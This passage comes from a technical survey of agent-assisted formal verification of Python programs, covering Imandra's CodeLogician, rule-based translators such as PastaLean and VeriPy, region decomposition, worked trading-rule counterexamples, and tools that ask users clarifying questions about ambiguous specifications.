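The agent is built on LangGraph, a framework for agents that work in steps and keep a record as they go. CodeLogician's record, which Imandra calls the state, contains the source program, the information collected about it, the IML model, the model's admission status, and any verification goals and requests for analysis. Each command reads or changes part of the state. The script in Imandra's *Python API Examples* uses three commands: `init_state` stores the program, `gen_formalization_data` collects the information for the translation, and `gen_model` writes the IML.

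Because the steps are separate, a person or another agent can intervene between them. Imandra lists commands for replacing the model, updating it after a change to the source, and updating the source after a change to the model. The stored intermediate results also help a reviewer find where an error arose. If the netting model had the payer and receiver reversed, for example, the reviewer could check whether the agent made the mistake when it refactored the Python or when it wrote the IML.

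For a whole repository, the server keeps such a record for each file and assigns the file one of four formalization levels:

- "Unknown": the agent has not yet formalized the file.
- "Error during validation": ImandraX rejected the model, for instance because of a missing definition or a function that may not terminate.
- "Admitted with opaqueness": ImandraX accepted the model, which contains opaque functions.
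- "Admitted transparent": ImandraX accepted the model, and nothing in it is opaque.

A model at a higher level leaves less undefined, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the source code. The repaired version of `total` would reach the highest level even if the original Python loop never stops on negative numbers.

The order in which the agent translates files also matters. In an example from Lin and colleagues, `helpers.py` depends on `math_ops.py` and `basic.py`, and `math_ops.py` depends on `basic.py`. The server starts with `basic.py`, then translates `math_ops.py` with the model of `basic.py` as context, and finally `helpers.py` with both models. In the opposite order, the functions that `helpers.py` imports would have no models yet and would have to be opaque. Python permits files to import each other in a circle, and then no order puts every file after the files it imports. In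 that case, at least one file has to start with opaque imports, unless the agent translates the files together.

A file needs a new model when its source changes, or when the source or formalization level of anything it depends on changes. An edit to `math_ops.py` therefore affects `helpers.py` but not `basic.py`, whose model the server reuses. If a developer saves a half-finished file that Python cannot parse, the server keeps the last working model until the error is gone. This avoids interruptions, but any proof about that model applies to an older version of the code, and users need to know this.

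When source code is edited and translated again, the language model may also change parts of the formal model that correspond to unedited code, because its output can vary between runs. A proof that worked before can then fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

### Translation by fixed rules

A translator with fixed rules avoids this instability because it always produces the same output for the same code. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) describes one that translates Python into Lean. Python's own parser first converts the program into a syntax tree, in which an expression such as `a + b` is a node with two branches. The translator has a rule for each kind of node and applies the rules recursively, translating `a` and `b` before combining the results.

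Gupta and colleagues don't use a language model to translate Python into Lean because it may fix bugs along the way. It can guess from a function's name and comments what the function is supposed to do, and write Lean that does that instead of what the Python does. The proof then succeeds even though the Python still has the bug. A rule that translates `<` doesn't take the programmer's intention into account, so it keeps the `<` even where the programmer should have written `<=`.

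PastaLean produced Lean code that passed Lean's type checks for about 92% of the programs in two collections of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and LeetCode, and for 98.5% in a third, LiveCodeBench. The translated programs gave the same answers as Python on all the tests for HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench and on 97% of those for LeetCode. However, PastaLean produces two versions of each program, and the tests ran on the one with floating-point numbers, while proofs are about the one with exact reals. A proof could therefore miss the rounding error in the netting program here too.

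Another difficulty arises when two names refer to the same list:

```python
def with_fee(prices):
    out = prices
    out.append(5)
    return out
```

In Python, `out` is a second name for the caller's list, so the caller's list grows too, which a programmer may not expect. PastaLean's default rules treat each value as if Python had copied it. The caller's list therefore stays the same in the Lean version, and one could prove that `with_fee` leaves its input unchanged. With this kind of bug, a translation error turns incorrect Python into correct Lean, which Gupta and colleagues think is "highly unlikely". PastaLean has an optional mode that models memory addresses and represents the sharing correctly, but proofs then have to deal with memory. IML has no changeable values either, so CodeLogician's language model would also have to notice the sharing and represent it explicitly.

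Still, errors in fixed rules are easier to deal with than a language model's errors. The copying rule fails the same way in every program, so its developers can document the limitation, and a user can look for shared lists before relying on a proof. Tolmach and Klaus add that fixing a rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas fixing one output of a language model doesn't prevent the same mistake in the next.

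Fixed rules also make a much stronger guarantee possible. Let T be the translator. One can try to prove, once and for all, that for every program p that T accepts and every input x,

run(p, x) = run(T(p), x).

A rule-based translator can be proved correct by induction on the structure of programs. For `a + b`, we assume that the translations of `a` and `b` are correct and show that the rule for `+` combines them correctly. Once every rule has such a proof, the result holds for every program the rules cover. Tolmach and Klaus cite CompCert, the verified C compiler, as the famous example. A language model has no fixed set of rules for such an induction, so each of its translations needs separate evidence that it is correct.

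Mechanical translators don't automatically come with this proof. The proof requires a formal semantics of the source language, and Python's official reference is written in English. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) presents fixed translators from Python to both Dafny and Lean, and states that no end-to-end proof of their correctness exists. Lwin used both translators on 25 pieces of code from seven repositories, and all the proofs succeeded. But the translators share some components, so an error in a shared component could affect both proofs.

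VeriPy rejects Python features it doesn't support, which is safer than guessing but limits what users can verify. It initially rejected a short Django function that reassigned one of its parameters, and Lwin had to extend the translator. A language model would probably have handled this easily. It can also leave out irrelevant details such as memory management, while a fixed translator reproduces the program at the level of detail its rules prescribe. It makes sense to use fixed rules wherever they cover the code and to let a language model propose the specification, the proof and the assumptions about libraries. PastaLean already works this way for specifications and proofs.

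Verified translators are also taking less work to build. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. A verified translator from Python would still need someone to write and check the semantics of Python.

Translation validation is a compromise between the two approaches. It involves proving that a particular output means the same as its input, rather than that the translator is always correct, so it works whether fixed rules or a language model produced the output. *ForTress* (2026) applies this to a language model's translations from Fortran to Python. For selected programs, it expresses in Lean the claim that the translation preserves the program's behaviour, and Lean checks a proof or refutation of that claim. However, a language model also helps to write the formal semantics of both languages, and an error there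 could allow a valid proof for a translation that changes what the program does.

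## What the engine can compute from the model

Once ImandraX has admitted a model, users and agents can do two main things with it. They can state a verification goal, which the engine tries to prove or refute. They can also request a region decomposition, which lists the cases a function distinguishes and what it returns in each.

### A ranking rule that contradicts itself

Imandra's standard example of a verification goal predates CodeLogician and uses a handwritten model. In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) modelled the rules of UBS ATS, a trading venue run by the bank UBS, in about 800 lines of IML. They worked from a filing UBS had sent to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes the venue as a "dark pool", a private venue that matches and executes orders.

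The venue ranks orders by price and then by time of arrival. It also accepts conditional indications, which express interest in a trade without yet committing to it. At equal prices, the model ranks two conditional indications by quantity. It ranks a firm order against a conditional indication by time, and puts the firm order first if the times are equal.

A ranking is only useful for sorting if it is transitive: if one order ranks above a second, and the second above a third, the first must rank above the third. In IML, where `==>` means "implies", one can write the goal as:

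```
let transitive side a b c mkt =
  let above x y = order_higher_ranked (side, x, y, mkt) in
  (above a b && above b c) ==> above a c
```

In the version that Imandra published as a notebook, the engine refuted this goal in 0.04 seconds. The counterexample was hard to take seriously, because the best offer in the market was −2,437 and one order had 8,367 shares left out of an original 3. The notebook then adds conditions to exclude such values, for example that prices are positive and that no order has more shares left than it started with. The engine found another counterexample, with three buy orders that all have an effective price of 8,858:

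| Order | Type | Time of arrival | Quantity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 1 | 1 |
| B | Conditional | 2 | 1 |
| C | Conditional | 0 | 0 |

A ranks above B because it arrived earlier, and B ranks above C because it is larger. But C ranks above A because C arrived earlier. Whichever order is placed first in the sorted list, one of the others outranks it, so the result depends on which pairs the sorting program compares. Order C has nothing left to buy, which the added conditions still permit. The same cycle would occur if B had a quantity of 2 and C had a quantity of 1.

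Counterexamples in Imandra are ordinary values that users can pass to the model's functions. For the first counterexample, the notebook runs the three comparisons and gets true, true and false, which confirms the refutation without relying on the engine's search.

This result applies to the written rules as Ignatovich and Passmore understood them. They had no access to the venue's code, did not consult UBS, and considered the filing ambiguous. The filing's quantity rule sets the order in which the venue sends invitations to the owners of conditional indications, but the model applies that rule in the same comparison that ranks firm orders. A venue that handled the two separately might not have the cycle. The model also omits the filing's last tie-break, which ranks conditional indications of equal size by time, but this doesn't affect the counterexample because B and C differ in size.

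A counterexample can also show that the goal is wrong. Ignatovich and Passmore stated that if two orders have the same arrival time, quantity and trading restrictions, the one with the more aggressive price should trade first. The engine refuted this too, because UBS let clients choose a setting that stopped certain orders from trading when their price limit was less aggressive than the midpoint of the market. The filing described this option, so the goal lacked an exception. Imandra says that in its industrial work people rarely get verification goals right the first time.

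### Bounded search and induction

The UBS goal involves no recursive functions, only case distinctions and simple arithmetic. According to Imandra's *Unrolling*, the engine's default search always settles goals of this kind in finite time. Recursive functions are harder, as this one from the same page shows:

```
let rec f x = if x <= 0 then 1 else f (x - 1)
```

Suppose the goal is to prove that `f x` equals 1 whenever x is below 99. The engine negates the goal and looks for an x below 99 where `f x` is not 1. It replaces the call `f x` with the function's definition, which settles the case where x is 0 or less but leaves a call to `f (x - 1)`. It then replaces that call in the same way, and so on, in a process called unrolling.

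At each step, the engine looks for a counterexample that doesn't depend on the calls it has not yet replaced. If it finds one, it has refuted the goal. If no counterexample is possible whatever those calls return, it has proved the goal for every input. Otherwise it continues, by default for up to 100 steps.

The engine finds a proof within the limit for x below 99, but for x below 100 it runs out of steps and returns "unknown". This "unknown" still rules out any counterexample the engine could have found within 100 steps, but it is not a proof.

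Induction removes the limit by proving the goal for every integer in two cases. If x is 0 or less, `f x` is 1 by definition. If x is larger, `f x` equals `f (x - 1)`, which we may assume is 1. ImandraX automates such arguments with a procedure that Imandra calls a waterfall. It keeps a pool of cases to prove, simplifies each one using known facts and arithmetic, and discards those it has proved. The goal is proved when the pool is empty.

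Imandra recommends unrolling before induction, because many goals that look true fail in some edge case. Trying to prove a false goal by induction wastes time, while unrolling may quickly return an input for which the goal fails.

### Splitting a function into regions

Someone has to think of a property before an engine can check it. Region decomposition doesn't require this. It splits the inputs of a function into finitely many groups, called regions, and each region has:

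- constraints, the conditions an input must meet to belong to the region;
- an invariant result, a value or formula for what the function returns throughout the region;
- sample points, concrete inputs that meet the constraints.

Imandra defines a decomposition as equivalent to a chain of conditions. If an input meets the first region's constraints, the chain returns that region's result; otherwise it tries the second region, and so on. Normally the regions don't overlap, and together they cover every input. According to Imandra, the engine also generates a proof that the regions combined reproduce the original function.

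The discount function from the background section has four regions:

| Customer | Amount | Invariant result |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 101 or more | 20 |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Standard | 101 or more | 10 |
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |

A separate tool turns each region into a Python test. Lin and colleagues print the two for standard customers, which amount to:

```python
assert discount(order(0, Standard())) == 0
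assert discount(order(101, Standard())) == 10
```

These tests cover both regions but only one side of the boundary. If a programmer wrote `amount >= 100` instead of `amount > 100`, both tests would still pass. A test at 100 would catch the mistake, because the function would return 10 instead of 0 for a standard customer. The constraints give the exact boundary, so a test generator could use 100 and 101 for each type of customer, with expected results of 10 and 20 for premium customers and 0 and 10 for standard customers.

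Decomposition also helps with the faulty edit that gave standard customers 25 on orders above 5,000. The edited function has a fifth region, for standard customers with orders of 5,001 or more, so the generated tests would include such an order even if the tester didn't know about the edit.

However, the new test would expect a discount of 25 and pass, because its expected value comes from the model, which the agent wrote from the edited program. To catch the mistake, someone would have to notice that 25 is wrong or run a test that was generated before the edit and happens to use an amount above 5,000. Generated tests can reveal differences between the program and its model, or between an old and a new version of the program, but not a mistake that the program and the model share.

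### Cases that are hard to see in the code

The discount function's regions are easy to find by reading it. An example adapted from Imandra is less obvious:

```
let inner x = if x <= 22 then x + 100 else 9

let outer x =
  if x >= 100 then 100
  else if 23 < x && x < 70 then x + 89
  else if x > 20 then inner x + 20
  else if x >= -1 then 103
  else 99
```

Working through the conditions by hand gives seven ranges:

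| x | Result of `outer x` |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | 100 |
| 70 to 99 | 29 |
| 24 to 69 | 89 + x |
| 23 | 29 |
| 21 or 22 | 120 + x |
| −1 to 20 | 103 |
| −2 or less | 99 |

The number 23 is a case of its own, where the function returns 29, compared with 142 at 22 and 113 at 24. Neither function mentions 23 as a special value, and the drop results from how their conditions combine. A tester who chose inputs from the thresholds in `outer` might well include 23, but one who chose a typical value from each branch would probably miss it.

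Real rules produce many more regions. Imandra's model of how the SIX Swiss Exchange prices certain trades has 44. Imandra's *Region Decomposition* gives the model's code. When the first buy order and the first sell order both accept any price and have the same size, the price depends on the second order on each side and on a reference price. Suppose the reference price is 10 and the second buyer offers 9. If the second seller asks 9.50, the trade takes place at 9.50, but if that seller asks 10.50, the price is 10. The regions for these two situations differ in one constraint.

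The number of regions depends partly on how a programmer wrote the function, because ImandraX derives them from the paths through the code. Two of the discount function's four regions return 10, so an optional operation that merges regions with equal results would leave three. This dependence matters for the benchmark discussed later, in which Lin and colleagues use region counts as an answer key. A function that loops over a list may follow a different path for each length, so a finite decomposition may require limiting the length or leaving a recursive call unexpanded.

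Users can restrict a decomposition with a side condition, a true-or-false function of the same inputs. For `outer`, the side condition `x > 23` leaves only the ranges 24 to 69, 70 to 99, and 100 or more. A side condition can also refer to the result. With `outer x = 29`, the decomposition gives the inputs for which the function returns 29, which are 23 and 70 to 99. In the SIX Swiss example, Imandra uses a side condition to select the inputs for which the exchange can determine a price.

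Side conditions can also make a failed verification goal more informative. A counterexample to the shop's promise might be a single order of 5,001. If the side condition is that the standard discount exceeds the premium discount, the decomposition describes every order that breaks the promise, namely those above 5,000.

Another way to simplify the output is to name basis functions, which the engine leaves unexpanded. Imandra's example compares two transactions by value and, if the first is not worth more than twice the second, by date. The date comparison checks the year, month, day, hour, minute and second in turn. The first difference can occur in any of these six fields and go either way, or all six can be equal, so the date comparison has 13 regions. The value comparison adds one more. With the date comparison in the basis, only two regions remain. In one, the first transaction is worth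 more than twice the second. In the other, it is not, and the result is whatever the date comparison returns.

With the date function `dt_less_than` in the basis, the list is shorter and much easier to read, but it no longer shows that the function returns true when the two dates are equal, despite its name. The thirteenth region of the full decomposition does show this, so it makes sense to decompose a function separately before putting it in the basis of another.

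### An order that expires too early

Lin and colleagues, all affiliated with Imandra, describe three financial programs they analysed with CodeLogician. They chose the cases and reported the results themselves, so the cases illustrate what the tool can do but not how often it succeeds.

One program models part of the London Stock Exchange. Before an auction, the exchange collects orders during a period called the auction call, then matches them all at once in a step called uncrossing. Under the exchange's rules, an order set to expire during the auction call must remain valid until uncrossing is complete, so that it can take part.

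Imandra also added an extension period to these rules. If certain market orders (orders to trade at the best available price) remain, the exchange postpones uncrossing by that period. The program protects orders from early expiry by moving their expiry to at least one tick after the scheduled uncrossing time, but it doesn't account for the extension.

The verification goal was that an order never expires on the same tick as an uncrossing. ImandraX refuted it with a run of two clock ticks. At the start the time is 2699, uncrossing is due at 2700, the order expires at 2700, market orders remain, and the extension is one tick. On each tick, the program advances the time, checks whether the order has expired, and only then checks whether to uncross:

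| Tick | Time | Expiry check | Uncrossing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2700 | Protected until 2701, so the order stays | Extension runs until 2701, so the exchange waits |
| Second | 2701 | Protection ends and the order expires | Extension ends and the exchange uncrosses |

On the second tick, the program removes the order just before the auction it should have taken part in. The error appears only when the protection and the extension both apply.

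This counterexample clearly applies to the Python program. Times are integers, so rounding doesn't affect the result, and tracing the two ticks through the printed Python code gives the same result. But the code never sets the flag for remaining market orders to true, so the problem occurs only in runs that start with the flag set. The result also doesn't show that the real exchange has this bug, because the extension feature in the model is Imandra's.

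The goal is weaker than the rule it came from. With an extension of two ticks, the same order would still expire at 2701, but uncrossing would happen at 2702. The order would miss the auction, but the run would not count as a violation because expiry and uncrossing would not coincide. A goal closer to the rule would require that no protected order expires before uncrossing is complete. Anyone repairing the program should prove that version, since a program that always removed orders well before the auction could satisfy the original goal.

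### Fees and minimum charges

Another of the programs calculates trading fees from the London Stock Exchange's price list. The exchange charges a percentage of a trade's value, subject to a minimum. It states rates in basis points (bp), where 1 bp is 0.01%.

The execution fee function has six regions, three for visible orders and three for orders hidden from other traders. Hiding an order adds 0.25bp to the rate. For both kinds of order, the trader receives a rebate if the rate is negative. Otherwise, the fee is either the percentage or the minimum, whichever is larger.

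The boundary between the percentage and the minimum is the trade value at which they are equal. If the rate is r and the minimum is m, the boundary value V satisfies rV = m, so V = m / r. For the standard rate of 0.45bp with a minimum of 11p,

V = £0.11 / 0.000045 = £2,444.44.

For the scheme called Package 1, with a rate of 0.15bp and a minimum of 5p,

V = £0.05 / 0.000015 = £3,333.33.

Below these values the trader pays the minimum. The boundaries reflect only the fee on each trade and leave out Package 1's monthly charge, which is £40,000 according to the London Stock Exchange's *Trading Services Price List* (2026).

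Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a £1,000 trade at the standard rate. The percentage charge would be 4.5p, so the trader pays the minimum of 11p. That is an effective rate of 1.1bp, about 2.4 times the stated rate, but they give it as 11bp and 24 times. The error arose in the explanation, which no engine checked, and does not appear in the engine's regions.

CodeLogician also proved two goals about the fees. One is that an order that must trade immediately or be cancelled costs exactly £0.01 more than an otherwise identical order that stays open for the day. The other is that liquidity providers, traders who commit to keeping offers in the market, pay nothing when their rate and minimum are both zero:

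```
fun (v : real) -> calculate_execution_fee v 0.0 0.0 false = 0.0
```

Lin and colleagues write that the second proof ensures that floating-point errors never cause an accidental charge. The proof cannot establish this, because the model uses exact real numbers and so has no rounding errors. The conclusion may still be correct for the Python program, since zero times any ordinary floating-point number is exactly zero, but that argument is separate from the proof.

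For the first goal, the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic could matter. If one order costs £0.11 and another £0.12, and a Python program stores both as floats, subtracting them gives 0.009999999999999995, so a test for a difference of exactly £0.01 would fail. The proof does show that, in the model, the charge is independent of the other parts of the fee, which is probably what a trading firm most wants to know. Accounting for rounding would require a floating-point model or a separate bound on the error.

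### Netting payments

The remaining case is the netting program whose main loop appears in IML in the previous section. Lin and colleagues checked that all balances add up to zero and that netting doesn't increase exposure, meaning that the sum of the balances' absolute values is no greater than the sum of the original payments. They report that CodeLogician found a bug related to each property.

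The first bug is that the program accepted negative payments. In the counterexample, the payment is −10,834 and the payer and receiver are both the empty string. Lin and colleagues calculate a net exposure of 10,834 + 10,834 = 21,668, which would be correct if the payer and receiver were different. But because they are the same, the published function would subtract the amount from a balance and then add it back to the same balance, leaving 0.

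The full program in the paper's appendix also rejects negative amounts and payments from a party to itself, so this counterexample would cause an error before netting began. The appendix may contain a partly corrected version. Accepting negative payments would be a defect in a program without these checks, but readers cannot reproduce it with the published program.

The exposure check has a more basic problem. As printed, it fails whenever there is only one ordinary payment. If A pays B 100, the balances are −100 and 100, so the net exposure is 200, but the payments total only 100. The check passes on the example in the program's documentation, where payments of 100, 50 and 30 produce balances of −70, 50 and 20, so the net exposure is 140 and the payments total 180.

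A sensible version of the check would count each payment twice, once for each party. Each payment changes two balances by at most its own amount, so the net exposure cannot exceed the doubled total as long as no amount is negative. Lin and colleagues report that CodeLogician proved the exposure goal for the corrected program. Since a correct engine cannot prove a false goal, either the goal or the model must have differed from the printed check.

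The other bug is the rounding error described in the previous section, for which Lin and colleagues don't give a counterexample. The program's check allows the balances to add up to as much as 10⁻¹⁰ above or below zero, but a large payment can cause a larger error. Suppose A pays B one billion and then pays C 0.1. Near one billion, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so Python cannot store A's balance exactly. The balances add up to about −2.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the check fails.

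To fix the rounding bug, Lin and colleagues replaced `float` with Python's `Decimal` type, which represents amounts such as 0.1 exactly. They also added input checks to the netting function. CodeLogician then proved that the balances add up to exactly zero. With `Decimal`, the program matches a model that uses exact real numbers much more closely, but not perfectly, because `Decimal` calculations round to 28 significant digits by default. For payments in whole pennies, rounding could begin only when balances reached about 10²⁶ pounds.

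## Asking a person when information is missing

Source code and comments often omit information an agent needs to write a faithful model or verification goal. The agent can leave the point open, make an assumption and record it, or ask a person. Questions take people's time, so an agent should ask only when the answer could change the result and the agent can't get it another way.

### Four kinds of gap

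The behaviour of outside code is the easiest detail to leave unspecified. Suppose the shop's program adds tax from an outside service to each order, and the goal is to prove that the total is never less than the order's amount. The agent can represent the service as an opaque function and submit the goal. If the engine proved it, nobody would need to know more about the service. Here the engine would instead return a counterexample, perhaps with a tax of −5, and the agent could then ask the precise question of whether the service can return a negative number.

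The service's documentation may already contain the missing information. Lahiri's system writes its assumptions about outside libraries from their documentation, and users can review these assumptions and correct mistakes. The agent needs to ask a person only if the documentation doesn't cover the point, and it can then record the answer as an axiom.

No document or engine can settle an ambiguous requirement. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no automatic check can establish whether a formula matches an informal requirement, since only the user knows what the requirement means. The agent still may not have to ask, because it can write one goal for each plausible reading and submit them all. For a function that always returns at least 1, both readings of "always returns a positive value" hold, and the agent can report both proofs.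 If one reading holds and the other fails, the verdict depends on which one the agent assumes, so it should ask the user or report both results.

Sometimes the code contradicts what its author wrote about it. A comment might say that a discount applies to orders "of 100 or more" while the code tests `amount > 100`. The agent should model the code as it stands and turn the comment into a goal. The engine then refutes the goal with an order of exactly 100, which proves that the code and the comment disagree but not which of them is wrong. Changing the model to match the comment would hide any bug in the code, and dropping the goal would hide the disagreement, so the agent should nearly always report the contradiction and ask which version the author wants.

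The last gap is the level of abstraction, for example whether to model rounding or memory. The agent can't leave this open, because every model has some level of detail. A sensible default is the simplest model that can express the goal, with a note of what it omits. If the agent asks, it should ask about the consequences of the choice. For example, it could ask someone who runs a payments business whether balances must add up to exactly zero or may be off by a millionth of a penny, since few such people could say whether the model should use exact reals or floating-point numbers.

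### When CodeLogician asks

Lin and colleagues write that CodeLogician can request human feedback when required information is missing or it detects an inconsistency. Imandra's *Introduction* to the tutorial describes the agent as "stuck" in such cases and gives an inconsistency in the source program as an example. Neither description specifies how the agent recognizes that information is missing.

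Users can control some of the interaction through settings. `confirm_refactor` lets them check the refactored code before the agent continues. `max_attempts_wo_human_feedback` limits how many times the agent may try to get a model admitted without help, and `max_attempts` limits the total number of attempts. Users can also choose whether to comment on error messages themselves or leave them to the agent.

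A limit on failed attempts helps when ImandraX keeps rejecting a model, but many of the gaps above never cause a rejection. If the agent misunderstands "positive", it still writes a well-typed goal, which ImandraX accepts. An agent that repairs the function `total` from the section on formal models succeeds on its second attempt, so it never reaches the limit. The user may then never learn of the endless loop.

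Asking the user to confirm the refactored code can catch errors that ImandraX accepts. In the netting program, a user might notice that the agent had swapped payer and receiver. But the user has to search a whole file to find the error, and the check doesn't cover verification goals.

Lin and colleagues do not measure how often CodeLogician asks a person for help or whether the person's answers improve its models. Their benchmark has seven metrics, such as how many edge cases an answer identifies, but none concerns questions to a person. The available evidence comes from other systems.

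### Letting the engine find the question

An engine can help an agent find a question that is both relevant and easy to answer. Suppose the shop's rule is "Orders between 100 and 500 get free delivery", and a language model translates it in two ways, one that includes the end points and one that excludes them. The agent can ask Z3 for an amount on which they differ:

```
(declare-const a Int)
(define-fun inclusive () Bool (and (>= a 100) (<= a 500)))
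(define-fun exclusive () Bool (and (> a 100) (< a 500)))
(assert (distinct inclusive exclusive))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Z3 returns `sat` with an amount of either 100 or 500. If it returns 100, the agent can ask, "Does an order of exactly 100 get free delivery?" The shopkeeper can answer without reading any logic. If Z3 had returned `unsat`, the two formulas would be equivalent, and the agent would have no difference to ask about.

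If the answer is yes, the agent can rule out the exclusive formula, but the inclusive one may also be wrong. If the shopkeeper means "from 100 up to but not including 500", an agent with only these two candidates would adopt the wrong rule for orders of 500. If it had started with all four combinations of end points, two would remain after the first answer, and a question about 500 would decide between them. The method can select the right formula only if the language model included it among the candidates. When each yes-or-no question splits the candidates evenly, n candidates require about log₂ n questions.

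The search should also be limited to cases that can occur. Two formulas might differ only for negative amounts, and a question about an order of −3 would confuse the shopkeeper. Adding the precondition `a >= 0` to the query excludes negative amounts.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that asks such questions about Java methods, using generated tests rather than a solver. A language model writes five candidate formulas for an English statement. Monty tests each candidate on the method and discards those that match the English poorly. From the rest, it picks the formula closest to the English among those that passed the tests, and the closest among those that failed. If both exist, whether the code is judged correct depends on which one the user meant, so Monty looks for a case on which the two formulas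 disagree.

One of Monty's examples is the requirement that after an insertion at a valid index, "the value at the index after insertion will be the inserted element". Two candidate formulas differed only when the inserted element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing object, because one of them could not compare `null` safely. Monty estimates how well each formula matches the English by using a language model to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. Both candidates got a perfect score, so this comparison missed the problem, which only showed up in the concrete case of inserting `null`. The requirement itself was hardly ambiguous, since few people would say that the list may hold something else at that index after `null` is inserted. The question therefore mainly exposed a badly written formula.

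Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 statements about 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, the first formula from the open-weight model GPT-oss was correct 85.3% of the time, while 92.8% of the formulas Monty returned with the same model were correct. Questions contributed little to this improvement, because only 9 of the 416 statements led to a question with a correct formula among the two options. Across all test sets and two language models, there were 31 such cases, and Monty ended up with a correct formula in 26. A program that knew the correct formula answered the questions in place of a person.

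Other systems use the same kind of comparison without necessarily consulting a person. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test on 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. A language model formalized each requirement five times, and a solver compared the results. For 12 requirements, the solver found a concrete state on which the formulas differed. After a clarification step guided by these states, all five versions of every requirement agreed. The clarified text now has one reading, but if a language model chose that reading, someone who knows the machine still has to confirm it. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) likewise returns the differences between candidate formulas to the language models that wrote them, until the models converge on one formula.

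### How well people answer

A good question is useful only if people answer it correctly. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, with 15 programmers and a tool called TiCoder. TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a function and some tests. It runs the tests on every version, asks the user about the test that splits the versions most evenly, and removes versions that conflict with the answer.

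Each programmer did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five versions of a function, one correct and four with bugs, and the programmer had to identify the correct one. One assistant showed all five versions immediately. Another first asked the programmer to accept or reject two tests, such as "the result for this input is 0". The third showed two inputs and asked the programmer for the outputs.

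| Assistant | Tasks answered correctly | Reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| Accept or reject a result | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| Supply the result | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time were not significant.

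One task shows why supplying a result is harder than judging a proposed one. The function had to find the smallest number, starting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. People did reject wrong results in another task, where the tool proposed that a check for lowercase text should accept "Hello_world".

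If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder permanently removes every correct version of the code. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip questions. Users can also mark a test as undefined when its input violates the precondition, as with the square root of −4.

TiCoder was also tested on standard programming problems with simulated users who always answered correctly. For GPT-4-32k on the MBPP set, one answer about a test raised the share of problems solved from 67.1% to 81.6%, and five answers raised it to 83.7%. These gains may not carry over to current models, which are much stronger, or to real users, who make mistakes. TiCoder also finds only the differences between candidate programs that its generated tests reveal. An engine with formal models of the candidates can search all inputs and may prove that there is no difference to ask about.

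A question can also describe a whole class of inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that writes multiple-choice questions. One example asks what a program should return when a table contains several rows for the same user. The options are one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Each option corresponds to a specification {P} C {Q}. They all share the precondition P, that the table has several rows for one user, but each has its own postcondition Q.

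Socrates looks for simple questions that eliminate many candidates whatever the user answers. If the largest group of candidates that share an answer contains a fraction m of the total, every answer eliminates at least 1 − m of the total. For example, a question that splits 12 candidates into three groups of four eliminates two thirds of them whatever the answer, while one that splits them into groups of ten, one and one may eliminate only a sixth.

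Barnaby and colleagues report that users answered these questions 38% more accurately than the questions in earlier methods, which asked users to label individual inputs. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them. The tasks involved transforming tables and structured data, editing images and searching for images. The method assumes a finite set of candidate programs that includes the right one, as in the delivery example. Because a language model translates the logical conditions into English, the user may answer a slightly different question from the one the engine computed.

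The people who used TiCoder and Socrates judged examples and short descriptions, which is easier than reading formulas. Liu and colleagues give an example from a 2022 study of misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a language for properties that unfold over time. In English, "the red light is on until the blue light comes on" doesn't make clear whether the red light then goes off. The obvious formula, `red U blue`, requires the blue light to come on eventually and the red light to be on at every moment before that, but it allows the red light to stay on afterwards. A reader who expects the red light to go off may approve the formula because `U` stands for "until", the word they had in mind.

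A tool can also show users which words each part of a formula came from. An earlier tool, nl2spec by Cosler and colleagues, does this for temporal logic, so that users can correct one part without rewriting the rest. In the lights example, however, `U` would be paired with the word "until", which could look correct to someone who has misunderstood both. Asking whether the two lights may be on at once would expose the misunderstanding.

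Specialists also find this kind of translation difficult. *NeuroSTAR* examined published benchmarks that pair English sentences with temporal-logic formulas and removed 48.43% of the data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. A person's approval of a generated formula after one reading is therefore only weak evidence that the formula is faithful.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

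Amazon offers a commercial service that checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy. It combines human review with automatic detection of ambiguity, as An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can then review. For each answer, several language models translate the claims into formulas, and an SMT solver compares the formulas with the rules.

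Reviewers can read the rules in logic or in English produced from a fixed "if ... then ..." template, which avoids the mistakes a language model can make in paraphrasing. An and colleagues note that careful review of every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when many complex rules interact. The service therefore generates test cases from the rules, so reviewers can judge a rule's consequences instead of its wording. It also warns about unused variables and contradictory rules.

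One example shows how a solver can discover a missing fact. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no.

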